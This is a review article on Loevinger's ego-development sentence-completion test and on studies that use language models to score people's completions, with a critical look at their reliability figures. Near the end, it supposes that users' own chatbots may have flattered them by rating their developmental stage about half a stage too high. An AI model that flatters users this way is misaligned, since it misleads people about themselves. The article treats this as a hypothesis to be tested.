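# Applying ego-development sentence-completion tests to language models

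## Ego development and how the sentence-completion test measures it

Ego development is psychologist Jane Loevinger's term for the sequence of increasingly complex ways in which a person understands self, others and rules. She measured it with the Washington University Sentence Completion Test (WUSCT), which has 36 unfinished sentences such as "When people are helpless…". People complete the sentences however they like, and a trained rater infers from their answers how far along the sequence they are. Since 2023, a few researchers have given tests of this kind to language models, and others have used language models as raters. The value of their results depends a good deal on how the test works with people.

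For Loevinger, the ego is the frame of reference through which a person makes sense of experience. This use of the word has nothing to do with vanity and little to do with Freud. Zavarella (2009), in *On Construction of a Manual for Item 27 on the SCTi-MAP*, traces the idea to Alfred Adler, who thought the ego could grow and master the instincts, and to Harry Stack Sullivan, who described a "self system" that stays stable by ignoring whatever does not fit it. Jean Piaget had studied the growth of children's reasoning and Lawrence Kohlberg the growth of moral judgement, and Loevinger took such kinds of growth to be parts of one thing. Osin, Voevodina and Kostenko (2023), in *A growing concern for meaning*, list four features that change together from stage to stage: impulse control and moral character, style of thinking, style of relating to others, and conscious preoccupations (what a person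 keeps thinking about).

Theorists disagree about whether ego development is a single trait. *Sentence completion assessments for ego development, meaning-making, and wisdom maturity, including STAGES* (Murray, 2017) reviews statistical studies in which answers to the test vary along one main factor. A single trait would produce that pattern, but so would separate traits that develop together. Theorists agree more on the order of the stages, which longitudinal studies broadly support.

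Loevinger used a questionnaire before she turned to free text. In a 1962 study, she and her colleagues gave 346 women an objective test of attitudes to family life. The answers formed a continuum rather than the clusters that the psychoanalytic theories of the day predicted. Authoritarian women who had trouble conceiving of an inner life were at one end, and flexible, permissive women were at the other. Kitty LaPerriere then studied mothers of children at a guidance clinic and found some who fell outside this range because they were antagonistic and resistant to any authority. This made authoritarianism a midpoint rather than an extreme. According to Zavarella, at this point Loevinger stopped thinking in terms of more or less of a trait and started thinking in terms of milestones, each with its own kind of markers. Agree-or-disagree items are poorly suited to identifying such milestones,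 because a rebel at an early stage and an independent thinker at a late one may both reject a statement praising obedience, for quite different reasons that show only when they write.

A second reason to prefer writing is that respondents have to produce a mature answer, not just recognise one as they would on a multiple-choice test. Murray notes that researchers often expect fixed-choice tests to give later-stage results for this reason. Psychologists call a test projective when it has no right answer and respondents reveal their assumptions in the answers they give. The drawbacks are that scoring takes long training and that people who think in complex ways but cannot put their thoughts into words will score too low.

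### The stages

Loevinger's scale now runs from E1 to E9. E1 covers infancy, before speech, so the test starts at E2. The descriptions below follow Osin and colleagues, with some detail from Zavarella.

| Stage | Name | How a person at this stage makes sense of things |
|---|---|---|
| E2 | Impulsive | Bodily feelings and immediate wants dominate; other people are nice or mean |
| E3 | Self-Protective | Controls impulses and surroundings in order to get what they want; it is me against the world |
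| E4 | Conformist | Identifies with a group, follows its rules, cares about appearance and belonging |
| E5 | Self-Aware | Notices exceptions to the rules and begins to notice an inner life |
| E6 | Conscientious | Judges by self-evaluated standards and ideals; thinks beyond personal concerns |
| E7 | Individualistic | Sees self and others as whole personalities; weighs own needs against obligations |
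| E8 | Autonomous | Accepts that some conflicts have no solution; looks for self-fulfilment |
| E9 | Integrated | Rare; searches for identity, much like Abraham Maslow's self-actualizing person |

Three invented endings to the stem "Rules are…" may illustrate the stages, though no rater has scored them. An early-stage answer might be "stupid, nobody tells me what to do". A Conformist might write "there for everyone and you should follow them". Someone at a late stage might write "a way of settling quarrels in advance, and I still have to decide what to do when two of them collide". All three concern obedience, but they differ in how many points of view the writer can hold at once.

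Nobody gives every answer at the same stage. People can still respond in earlier ways after they have grown past them. According to Murray (2020), in *Investigating the Validity of the Ogive Aggregation Method*, practitioners think it is healthier for a person's 36 answers to spread over at least three or four levels, and they see an unusually narrow spread as a possible sign of rigidity.

### Stems and instructions

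The stems touch on family ("Raising a family…", "My mother and I…"), authority ("Rules are…"), frustration ("If I can't get what I want…") and the self ("I am…"). The instruction is "Please complete the following sentences." Respondents get no hint of what a good answer would be. This matters because asking people for mature answers raises their scores a little. Endings range from a single word to, occasionally, several paragraphs.

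The test does not depend heavily on the exact wording of its stems. Loevinger changed them many times before settling on a final set, and O'Fallon and Murray, in *STAGES speciality inventories*, see nothing particularly special about the ones she kept. Her first form was for women and girls and included stems such as "A pregnant woman…". A men's form followed, and in 1985 she revised the test to suit both sexes better. It still has a male and a female version, and she designed each 18-stem half to work as a short test. Even shorter tests are internally consistent. In 740 protocols (a protocol is one respondent's full set of completions), Murray computed Cronbach's alpha, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the items of a test agree with one another, and found .92 with ten stems and .85 with five. The stem "I am…" correlated least with the others.

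### Scoring one completion

The rater scores each completion separately, without regard to the rest of the protocol. The scoring manual has a section for every stem. Within it each stage has its own list of answer categories, with examples under each category. Loevinger and her co-author Ruth Wessler laid down five rules for using it, which Zavarella reproduces. In short:

1. Match the completion to a category in the manual and give it that category's stage.
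2. If the completion combines ideas into a more complex thought, go one stage above its highest element.
3. If it combines ideas without adding complexity, choose the less frequent category or the higher one.
4. If the answer is meaningful but no category fits, use the general theory of the stages.
5. If the answer is missing or too fragmentary to mean anything, score it as Conformist (E4).

Raters use much of their judgement to tell the second case from the third. "A good wife – treats her husband with love and understanding" counts as one idea because "love and understanding" is a stock phrase. Someone who calls themselves "too shy and self-conscious" has also expressed one idea twice. By contrast, one writer completed "When they talked about sex, I…" by saying that they felt uneasy, joined in anyway, and tried to change the subject. Loevinger and Wessler class this answer as a true compound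 because it contrasts a feeling with two pieces of behaviour.

Under the last rule, a blank counts as a Conformist (E4) answer, whereas most tests would treat it as missing data. A respondent who left several stems empty would therefore receive several E4s.

### From 36 scores to one

The rater now has 36 stage scores and must combine them into a single stage, the total protocol rating. Loevinger's tradition has two methods for this. The usual one is the ogive rule, named after the statistical term for a cumulative curve. The rater starts at the highest stage and checks whether enough completions are at that stage or above. If so, that stage is the rating; if not, the rater moves down a stage. Below E5, the rater instead checks whether there are enough very low completions, starting with the lowest stage. If there are too few of these as well, the protocol is rated E4 by default. The other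 method is the item sum, which adds up the scores with a weight of 2 for the lowest stage, 3 for the next, and so on. On Loevinger's scale, each weight is the number in the stage's label.

The following example applies both rules to an invented protocol. The cutoffs are the ones Murray gives for STAGES, a later scoring system described below, applied to the corresponding stages of Loevinger's scale. Murray describes the STAGES procedure as Loevinger's with levels added, but the cutoffs for the highest stages follow Loevinger's student Susanne Cook-Greuter, who required more evidence than Loevinger did.

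| Stage | Completions | At this stage or above | Cutoff | Added to item sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| E8 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| E7 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 21 |
| E6 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 60 |
| E5 | 12 | 26 | 17 | 60 |
| E4 | 8 | – | default | 32 |
| E3 | 2 | – | 7 at E3 or below | 6 |
| E2 | 0 | – | 7 at E2 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | | | 187 |

Starting from the highest stage, the protocol misses the cutoffs for E9, E8 and E7, then exactly meets the one for E6, so its ogive rating is E6. The item sum of 187 gives the same result, because Loevinger's ranges, as Murray reports them, are 146 to 162 for E4, 163 to 180 for E5 and 181 to 200 for E6. The mean item score, however, is 5.2, which rounds to E5. The ogive and item-sum rules both credit people for their better answers, on the theory that a high answer is hard to produce by luck, while anyone can easily give a low one.

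If the rater moves one completion from E6 to E5, the count at E6 or above falls to 13 and the ogive rating drops a whole stage, to E5. The item sum goes from 187 to 186 and stays in the E6 range. At lower stages, one completion can change the ogive rating even more. A protocol with thirteen completions at E6, three at E5, thirteen at E4 and seven at E3 misses the E5 cutoff by one, then meets the condition for E3, so its rating on these cutoffs is E3. Raising a single answer from E4 to E5 moves the rating up two stages, to E5. (Murray gives an example with nineteen answers at the equivalent of E6 and seven near the bottom, but by his printed table that protocol would pass the cutoff of 14 before the low answers were counted.) Such changes average out in a study of several hundred people, but not in one that rests on one or two protocols.

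The reasoning behind the cutoffs is that rare answers are strong evidence. Loevinger took it from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let *p* be the share of the population at some stage, *t* the chance that a person at that stage gives an answer typical of it, and *f* the chance that anyone else does. After *x* such answers, the probability that the person is at the stage is

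P = p·tˣ / (p·tˣ + (1 − p)·fˣ)

With made-up values of 5% for *p*, 25% for *t* and 5% for *f*, the probability is 87% with three answers and 97% with four, so the cutoff for 95% confidence is four.

Murray's statistical consultants objected to almost every part of this method, and one called it "indefensible". The formula treats one person's answers as independent evidence when they are not, and small changes in the three guessed values change the result a lot. Cook-Greuter herself had found the formula unsuitable at the top of the scale and set the number there by judgement. Murray proposes averaging the six highest scores and rescaling the result, which avoids the cliffs. He works closely with the developers of STAGES and acknowledges a possible bias toward it, but such a bias would not affect the arithmetic above. Raters can correct a borderline case by adjusting the rating after considering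 the whole protocol, though Murray estimates that they do so less than 10% of the time.

### Where the manual came from

The scoring manual is based on real people's answers, and Loevinger arrived at its form after discarding an earlier version. Loevinger (1985) recalls in *This Week's Citation Classic* that a graduate student, Elizabeth Nettles, wanted to check the family questionnaire against a sentence-completion test and needed a way to score the answers. The group postulated four levels and typed one page of examples for each stem. According to Murray's 2017 review, they sorted the first completions by discussing each one and trying to imagine the kind of person who would write it. Loevinger reread the resulting manual and judged it useless for scoring new answers, because a list of examples didn't explain why an answer belonged to its level.

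Loevinger's group sorted all answers to a stem at a given stage into categories and named each category after what its answers had in common. Later they wrote down why they had placed categories where they did and added cross-references to the ones that raters confused. Grouping also let the researchers test a category's placement against data once it held enough answers, by checking whether the people who gave those answers also scored at that stage on the rest of the test. For most categories, this internal consistency decided the final placement. Critics objected that some of the decisions were not logical enough, and Loevinger conceded that theory and data did not always agree. She also acknowledged that no data can help place an answer that only one person has ever given.

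As evidence accumulated, the four levels grew to about ten. Loevinger and Wessler published the manual in 1970, and Lê Xuân Hy and Loevinger published a new one in 1996 for the revised stems, with the same five rules. Adding a single stem takes a lot of work. For her thesis, Zavarella tried to add "People who step out of line at work—" and sorted 627 answers into categories. This is also why the manuals are so long. Those used by Cook-Greuter and her colleagues have more than 300 pages and 16,000 examples.

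Practitioners say that raters score structure, meaning how the writer organises the material, rather than the answer's topic or opinion. Raters look at whether there is one point of view or several, whether a rule admits exceptions, and whether two conflicting things can both be true. The procedure only partly achieves this aim, because its categories are groups of answers with a common theme. A rater who matches an answer to a category is therefore matching content first, and relying on the manual to have linked that content to the right structure. Murray points out that vulgar language or a mention of violence can push an answer into the lowest stages, whatever the writer is otherwise capable of. Matching by theme mostly works for people, because certain themes and ways of thinking did occur together in the samples behind the manual.

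### MAP, STAGES and DSCT

Three other instruments come up in work with language models. The Maturity Assessment Profile (MAP) is Cook-Greuter's revision of the WUSCT. It keeps most of the stems, adds some about work, and organises the scoring around a person's growing capacity to take perspectives on themselves. It also divides the top of Loevinger's scale into two stages, Construct-Aware and Unitive.

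STAGES, Terri O'Fallon's scoring system, has twelve levels from 1.0 to 6.5. A rater scores each completion by asking the same three questions about its language, whatever the stem, rather than matching it to a book of examples. Total STAGES scores closely track MAP scores up to level 4.5, but Murray, in *A response to an examination of the STAGES scoring system*, denies that anyone ever presented STAGES scores as replicas of MAP scores.

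The Developmental Sentence Completion Test (DSCT) dates from 2026 and has 20 stems. It reports results on a scale of stages 1 to 5 from the psychologist Robert Kegan, whose theory describes growth as becoming able to examine assumptions that previously shaped one's thinking unnoticed. Kegan developed his stages with a structured interview. His theory covers much of the same ground as Loevinger's, but the two scales are different, and Kegan's stages can't be treated as renumbered E-stages.

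Stage numbers are easy to confuse because they differ between scales. "Stage 4" is Conformist on Loevinger's current scale but Conscientious in MAP, which keeps her older numbers. Kegan's fourth stage is also closest to Conscientious, while level 4.0 in STAGES corresponds to Individualistic. Murray aligns the scales roughly as follows, but warns that the levels do not match exactly.

| Loevinger | MAP | STAGES | Nearest Kegan stage |
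|---|---|---|---|
| E2 Impulsive | 2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| E3 Self-Protective | 2/3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| E4 Conformist | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| E5 Self-Aware | 3/4 | 3.0 | – |
| E6 Conscientious | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| E7 Individualistic | 4/5 | 4.0 | – |
| E8 Autonomous | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| E9 Integrated | 5/6 | 5.0 | – |

### How well trained raters agree

To claim that a machine scores sentence completions as well as a person, we need a figure for how well people score them. For Loevinger's system, the usual figure is exact agreement between raters in 60% to 86% of cases. *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions* (Madl and Cook-Greuter, 2026) cites that range as a benchmark for whole protocols. Murray's 2017 review attributes the same two numbers to Loevinger and Wessler's 1970 book, where they are the lowest and highest figures for individual stems, with an average of 77%. Figures for stems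 can't stand in for figures for whole protocols, because errors on single completions partly cancel out in the total. The 79% that Madl and Cook-Greuter quote from a recent study may be a better figure for total ratings on the WUSCT.

The benchmark for Cook-Greuter's system is about 85% exact agreement on the total rating, which candidates must also reach to be certified as raters. Candidates train until they agree with scores that follow Cook-Greuter's own standard, so the figure measures agreement with that standard. In one study, raters she had not trained reached 72%. Older work on the WUSCT also hints that agreement depends on shared training. Zavarella reports reliabilities of .86 among raters Loevinger had taught in person and .89 to .92 among raters who had taught themselves from the book, but only .76 between raters from the two groups.

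Percentage agreement also overstates raters' skill when most answers fall in a few stages. Madl and Cook-Greuter describe a pool of 43,933 completions with stages from several laboratories, of which 86.4% are at E4, E5 or E6. A rater who assigned E5 to every completion without reading it would be exactly right on 36% of them and within one stage on 86.4%.

Weighted kappa is the standard remedy. It compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement one would expect if each assigned stages at their usual rates but at random:

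κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. In the common quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the distance, so it is 1 for E5 against E6 and 9 for E4 against E7. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A rater who always writes "E5" would also get 0. Murray's 2017 review cites an average weighted kappa of .73 for trained people scoring single completions, with stems ranging from .47 to .93, so some stems are evidently much harder to score than others.

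People cluster in the middle stages, much as their answers do. Osin and colleagues gave an 18-stem version to Russian-speaking volunteers, most of them students or graduates. Of the 362 people in their breakdown by stage, 57 were at E4, 138 at E5 and 98 at E6, or 81% in total. Only 41 were at E7 or above. The true proportions are uncertain because nobody has tested a random sample of a whole population. Every dataset also has few cases at the late stages, and the pool of 43,933 completions contains only 14 at E9.

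A language model can be either the respondent or the rater in this procedure. As the respondent, it completes the stems, and somebody scores the text as they would a person's. As the rater, it reads what people wrote and assigns the stages. Success in one role is no evidence of success in the other. A model rater is comparatively simple to check, because human scores exist for the same completions. When the model is the respondent, even the human score is in doubt, because the manual's categories were derived from people's responses.

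## How well language models score completions written by people

Researchers who give a sentence-completion test to language models mostly use a language model to score the answers too. *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco, 2026) introduced the DSCT and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate the answers of 29 models, including Gemini's own. No person checked those ratings. Stages assigned this way are only as reliable as the rater, and the obvious way to test a model rater is to give it completions that people wrote and human raters have already scored. Three studies published between February 2025 and August 2026 do this, each with a different scoring system and a different way of using the model.

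### Prompting a model with the STAGES questions

The simplest approach is to put the scoring rules into a prompt, as Bronlet (2025) did with STAGES in *Leveraging on large language model to classify sentences*. STAGES raters ask the same three questions about every stem, so three prompts cover the whole test.

The question in the first prompt is whether a sentence is concrete (about things one can see or touch), subtle (about ideas, values or plans) or "metaware" (about awareness itself and the assumptions behind what people take to be real). In the second prompt, it is whether the sentence is about an individual or a collective, and in the third, whether it is passive or active. The answers combine in 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 ways, one for each STAGES level. Levels are half a point apart, so a wrong answer to the third question moves the score by half a point, one to the second moves it by one point,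 and an error of one category on the first moves it by two points.

Bronlet began by giving seven models the same draft prompts and 32 sentences that an expert had scored.

| Rater | Average score | Standard deviation of differences from expert | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.97 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.91 | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.84 | 0.88 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 3.55 | 0.94 | 2.5 |
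| Claude Opus | 4.14 | 0.98 | 3 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 4.48 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.86 | 0.86 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.91 | 0.92 | 3 |

Madl and Cook-Greuter describe the largest of these errors as three full stages. On the STAGES scale, three points is six levels, roughly the distance from Self-Protective to Autonomous. The differences in average scores are at least as worrying. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, both from the same company, scored the same sentences with the same prompts, but their average scores differed by 1.36 points, or nearly three levels.

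GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores came closest to the expert's, but Bronlet chose GPT-4o because it accepts longer inputs. He revised the prompts after studying the sentences it had misclassified, but adding instructions sometimes made the results worse. Scores varied from run to run even after he set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. He therefore took the median of several runs for each sentence, settling on ten after trying between 3 and 30.

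For the final test, Bronlet used 58 other sentences with expert scores. The weighted kappa was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.89), numerically close to the average of 0.73 that trained people reach on single completions. The sentence-by-sentence scores, which he prints in full, look less impressive. The model matched the experts exactly on 21 sentences (36%), fewer than the 26 it would have matched by giving every sentence a 4.0. It was one level off on 23 and at least two levels off on the other 14.

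Both results are correct. Quadratic kappa penalizes large errors most, and the test sentences cover nearly the whole scale, from "A man's job is to work" at 1.5 to a few mystical descriptions of a good boss at 6.0. A rater that usually tells such extremes apart gets a high kappa even if it often confuses neighbouring levels. People's protocols cluster in the middle of the scale, so confusing neighbouring levels matters more when scoring them.

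In 12 of the 14 larger errors, the model's score was too low. Five of those scores were exactly two points too low, which happens when the model picks a category one step too simple on the first question. For example, experts gave "For me, development is extremely hard but rewarding" a 3.0, and the model gave it a 1.0, as if development were something one could see or touch. The largest error was a score that was too high. The model gave 6.5, the top of the scale, to one writer's wish that humanity would solve its problems with an "integral way of thinking", which the experts scored at 4.0. Theorists in this field often use the word "integral", and the model may have treated the vocabulary as evidence of a higher level.

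Some of the disagreement may come from differences between scoring systems rather than from the model. Bronlet compares the model's STAGES scores with expert scores that he labels as MAP. Some of the sentences come from a collection by Lanning and colleagues, which Madl and Cook-Greuter describe as scored with Loevinger's manual. The text of his article does not explain how he converted these scores to the STAGES scale, where a 4 in MAP corresponds to about 3.5. MAP and STAGES may also give different scores to a single sentence even when people apply both correctly. *The validation of a new scoring method for assessing ego development* (O'Fallon, Polissar and colleagues, 2020) presented the evidence for STAGES, but Murray, one of its authors, points out that it compared the systems on final scores over 36 completions.

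Bronlet wanted a tool for groups and organisations, so he also tested averages. He drew 5,000 random sets of ten sentences from the same 58, averaged each set's expert scores and model scores, and found a weighted kappa of 0.71 between the averages. He regards this as support for using the method on aggregated data. However, each set mixed sentences from many writers, whereas ten sentences from one real respondent would share that person's way of thinking. The narrow confidence interval (0.69 to 0.72) is also misleading, because the 5,000 sets overlap and all draw on the same 58 sentences.

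Averaging also cannot remove an error that most sentences share, because it only cancels errors that go in opposite directions. Over the 58 sentences, the model's mean is 3.41 and the experts' is 3.71, and a larger sample of similar sentences would not close that gap. Bronlet acknowledges that 58 sentences may be too few to generalise from. He declares no conflict of interest. He also writes that he does not intend his work to lead to automated assessment of individuals, although in his abstract he includes individuals among those whose scores the method can calculate.

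### Seventy-five rubrics and a classifier

Madl and Cook-Greuter doubted that prompting would be enough and built a longer pipeline. A language model rates each completion on many narrow qualities, and a statistical formula, rather than the model, converts those ratings into a stage.

1. **Adapting the model.** They started from Qwen2.5, a model with 72 billion parameters that they could run on their own servers, which kept participants' answers private. After some general training, they trained it on 14,264 pairs of interpretations drawn from Cook-Greuter's scoring manual and related papers. In each pair, the preferred interpretation gave a manual example its correct stage. The rejected one came from the most similar example at a neighbouring stage. The model thus practised the distinctions that raters find hardest. From then on they left it unchanged.

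2. **Evolving the rubrics.** A rubric here is a short scale for rating one quality of a completion. The first rubrics covered the four areas in which Loevinger described development, such as interpersonal style. The model rewrote and combined them over many generations. In each generation, the researchers tested how well the ratings predicted the human stages in the pool of 43,933 completions scored in Loevinger's tradition. They dropped any rubric whose removal cost no accuracy, and stopped when accuracy had improved by less than 1% over ten generations. Seventy-five rubrics remained.

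3. **Rating a protocol.** The model rates each of the 36 completions from 1 to 10 on each rubric, which makes 2,700 ratings per person. One rubric concerns intrinsic motivation. A completion about money or status gets 1 to 3, one that balances fulfilment with practical needs gets 4 to 6, and one that looks beyond rewards altogether gets 7 to 10.

4. **Averaging.** For each rubric, the software averages the 36 ratings. The protocol is now a list of 75 numbers. Separate program code adds measures of how complex the language is.

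5. **Choosing a stage.** A multinomial logistic classifier, a standard method for choosing among several categories, calculates a probability for each stage and the software picks the most probable.

If *x* is the list of averages for one protocol, the classifier gives stage *k* the probability

P(k) = exp(bₖ + wₖ·x) ÷ Σⱼ exp(bⱼ + wⱼ·x)

Here *wₖ* is a list of weights that set how much each average counts for or against stage *k*, *bₖ* is a constant, and the sum runs over all stages. The researchers fitted the weights and constants to total protocol ratings that Cook-Greuter assigned.

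Unlike a human rater, the pipeline has no categories to match and no ogive rule, and it applies the same rubrics to every stem. It has to reproduce the total protocol rating from averages, without counting how many completions belong to each stage.

### How closely the pipeline matches Cook-Greuter's ratings

The main test used protocols from 851 people aged 25 to 65, most of them with at least a bachelor's degree. Cook-Greuter had scored every protocol herself. The researchers divided the people into ten groups, fitted the classifier on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. The pipeline assigned the same stage as Cook-Greuter to 86.1% of protocols (95% interval 83.8% to 88.4%), with a weighted kappa of 0.93. Nearly all its errors were one stage off.

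These people were at only five MAP stages, from 3/4 (Self-Aware) to 5/6 (Construct-Aware), so the result doesn't cover accuracy on Conformist or earlier protocols. The pipeline correctly identified 20 of the 30 protocols at stage 5/6.

Madl and Cook-Greuter compared the pipeline with several simpler methods:

| Method | Exact agreement with the expert |
|---|---|
| Classifier using word counts | 35.8% |
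| Always choosing the most common stage | 36.3% |
| Classifier using sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted with the scoring manual | 40.1% |
| o3, prompted with the scoring manual | 44.9% |
| The adapted Qwen model, asked directly for a stage | 59.2% |
| Full pipeline | 86.1% |

The first three rows show that word choice and topic alone hardly help. The next two support Madl and Cook-Greuter's conclusion that prompting a general-purpose model with the manual does not produce expert-level scores. That conclusion is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because they did not test prompting thoroughly. Their prompt was a single instruction to score the test by Cook-Greuter's system and "Only output stage and nothing else", followed by the manual. They do not report revising the prompt or repeating runs, both of which Bronlet did.

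The models were also old by the time the article appeared in August 2026. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and the o3 version from April 2025. Xiao and colleagues tested newer models, but on Kegan's scale and without a Loevinger or Cook-Greuter manual, so their results can't replace these two rows. The 40.1% and 44.9% come from two models given one bare prompt, and current models might do considerably better.

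The paper also gives conflicting accounts of what material those two models scored. They received people's raw responses according to the results section, but according to the ethics section, no participant data went to an outside service and the OpenAI models were tested only on example material from the manual. If the ethics section is right, the two percentages come from different material than the 86.1%, and the comparison is loose.

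The 59.2% is more informative, because the adapted model scored all 851 protocols. It had trained on the manual's examples and still disagreed with Cook-Greuter on about two protocols in five. Madl and Cook-Greuter credit the evolved rubrics with the rise from there to 86.1%. But the full pipeline also included a classifier that learned from about 766 protocols with Cook-Greuter's ratings each time they fitted it, while the model scoring directly had no rated protocols to learn from. If that model was consistently half a stage too strict, a classifier could have learned to correct it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the evolution contributed. A fairer test would pair the same classifier with 75 rubrics that a person had written and that had not been evolved.

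Since the model had been trained on the manual, Madl and Cook-Greuter also checked whether its training data had included the test answers. Of 29,934 completions, 354, mostly short stock answers, had the same wording as an example in the manual. The pipeline was no more accurate on protocols containing one of these (85.8%) than on the rest (86.2%), so memorised examples do not explain the result.

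### The blinded test and the problem of circularity

In the main test, the classifier learned from some of Cook-Greuter's ratings and then predicted others. Published figures for agreement between human raters compare two people who trained separately, which is a harder test. Madl and Cook-Greuter acknowledge this difference and report a second test that is closer to the human comparison. A rater trained by Cook-Greuter's firm scored 47 protocols from a study that compared meditators with a control group, and neither the rater nor the pipeline had access to the other's scores. Their scores matched exactly on 40 protocols (85.1%).

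This is the best evidence that a model-based system can score as well as a certified person, but the sample is small. With 47 protocols, the 95% interval runs from roughly 72% to 93%, and raters outside Cook-Greuter's own training reached 72% agreement in an earlier study. Sara Lazar of Harvard Medical School verified the procedure and the numbers, but she is not a complete outsider, because she co-authored a 2021 study of the same cohort with Cook-Greuter and has a paper in preparation with Madl.

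More seriously, the expert whose ratings define the right answer is one of the article's two authors. Her firm, Cook-Greuter and Associates, trains raters in the system, so she has an interest in showing that its scores are reproducible. Licensing limits prevent the authors from releasing the full set of rubrics or the model. They have published the pipeline's predictions and offer researchers access to a frozen version, so outsiders can check the reported accuracy but can't repeat the work that produced the rubrics.

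Using a different expert would not remove the circularity. Ego development has no standard independent of scorers, so a sentence-completion score can only be checked against another judgement of the same sentences. Madl and Cook-Greuter state the objection that a system trained to copy expert scores might learn a scorer's habits and nothing deeper about people, and they give four replies.

The first argument is that the crudest shortcuts fail, as the results for word counts and embeddings show. This is persuasive but limited, and the researchers acknowledge that subtler shortcuts remain possible, such as the eloquence that comes with education.

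Their second reply is that the rubrics work across scoring traditions. The rubrics evolved on completions scored in Loevinger's tradition and then helped predict Cook-Greuter's ratings. They also tracked the ratings of a third group of scorers, who had rated 446 people on the WUSCT. Among those people, scores on the five main personality traits explained 17% of the variation in stage, and adding the indicators built from the rubrics raised this to 76%. So the pipeline has not merely learned one person's quirks. But this test would not detect a scoring habit that the traditions share, because Cook-Greuter's system grew out of Loevinger's and the model had trained on Cook-Greuter's manual before the rubrics evolved.

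The blinded comparison is their third reply, and it has the same limit, since the human rater learned the same system.

The fourth reply matters most, because it uses evidence that no ego-development rater produced. Among the meditators and controls of the blinded test, the emotional indicator correlated at 0.47 with a problem-solving test of emotional reasoning. Other indicators correlated with self-reported autonomy and with how coherently people told stories about their own lives. The indicators did not significantly improve predictions of neuroticism or extraversion, which fits the theory. These results make it likely that the rubrics measure something real about the writers, but they do not show that it is ego development. Some of the outside measures, including the life stories, are also judgements of written text, so a person who writes well might do well on both.

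Madl and Cook-Greuter claim only that the pipeline agrees with a scoring tradition about as often as that tradition's trained raters do. Whether the tradition is right about people is a separate question. The same limit applies to human raters, who earn their certificates by agreeing with Cook-Greuter.

### Kegan stages from twenty completions

The third study used recent general-purpose models with a short prompt and no manual, which is closer to everyday practice. Xiao and colleagues recruited 83 people through email lists and gave them the 20-stem DSCT under the neutral title "Situational Sense-Making Questionnaire". Participants had an average age of 32 and came from 19 countries, though the stems were in English. About four in five used chatbots daily.

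Three people rated every set of answers in Kegan's stages, with half-steps such as 3/4 for someone between stages 3 and 4. Their training was limited to a "basic orientation" to the theory and a brief guide. All three agreed on 23 people, two agreed on another 52, and all three differed on the remaining 8. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.31. It counts only exact matches as agreement, so a half-stage difference lowers it as much as a two-stage difference. Weighted kappas, which account for the size of the difference, ranged from 0.49 to 0.81 depending on the pair of raters.

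Xiao and colleagues took the majority rating as the reference, or the middle rating where all three differed. They then gave the same answers to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a prompt that cast the model as an expert in Kegan's theory and asked for a stage and a one-line reason. On simulated personas, both models had recovered every intended stage. With real people, the weighted kappa between model and human ratings was 0.49. The two matched exactly in 46.3% of cases and were within half a stage of each other in 82.9%. (The article reports these results for "the LLM evaluator" without identifying which model, or which combination of the two, it means. Its percentages also fit 82 people, not 83.)

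The 82.9% is less impressive than it seems, because most people were at similar stages. Of the 75 people on whom at least two raters agreed, 63 were at stage 3, 3/4 or 4, so a rater who wrote "3/4" for everybody would have been within half a stage for 84% of them. Exact agreement is a better measure, and on that the model did somewhat better than a rater who wrote "4" for everybody, who would have been right for 37%.

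Weighted kappas allow a fair comparison between the model and the human raters. The model agreed with the reference about as well as the two human raters who agreed least with each other. Some of the model's disagreement must come from inconsistency in the reference, which limits how closely any rater can match it. It is unclear from this study whether the model would do better or worse in a study with certified raters.

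The model was also stricter than the humans. It gave 31 people a lower stage than the reference did and 13 a higher one, and its average was 3.44, compared with 3.62 for the reference. A separate analysis, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each answer individually, suggests why short tests are hard to score. The evidence was spread very unevenly over the stems, and one stem, "When both choices feel right…", accounted for about a quarter of the predictive weight in a statistical model of the final human ratings. A vague answer to that stem could deprive a rater of much of the available information.

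### When people's own chatbots judge them

Xiao and colleagues also tried assessing people without the questionnaire. They invited participants to ask their usual chatbot to assess them from their chat history, and to report the result. For 69 people, they could compare the chatbot's rating with two ratings based on the questionnaire, one from human raters and one from the model.

| Rater and text | Average Kegan stage |
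|---|---|
| Participant's own chatbot, from chat history | 4.15 |
| Human raters, from the questionnaire | 3.67 |
| Model rater, from the questionnaire | 3.53 |

The chatbots placed people about half a stage above the human raters, and their ratings had almost nothing to do with the human ones. The kappa was 0.02, and in 41% of cases the two were at least a full stage apart. Eleven of 77 chatbot responses contained no stage at all, nine of them from ChatGPT. (These counts do not quite fit together either, as they leave 66 usable responses for a comparison of 69.)

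Xiao and colleagues attribute the upward shift mainly to the medium, arguing that the same person appears more independent in unstructured conversation than in answers to the test. They may be right, since people often bring chatbots plans, decisions and work problems, and naturally sound self-directed when writing about them. But the rater also changed. The same one or two models rated everyone's questionnaire under a fixed prompt, while each person's chat history was rated by whichever chatbot they used, which gave its rating directly to them. If the chatbots tended to flatter their users, that would produce the same upward shift.

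A simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Participants could export their chats, and one model could rate both the chats and the questionnaires without knowing who wrote them. If the chats still scored half a stage higher, the medium would explain the difference. The existing result is good evidence against asking a chatbot for one's own stage, but it does little to show why the answer is too high.

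### What a model-assigned stage can be trusted for

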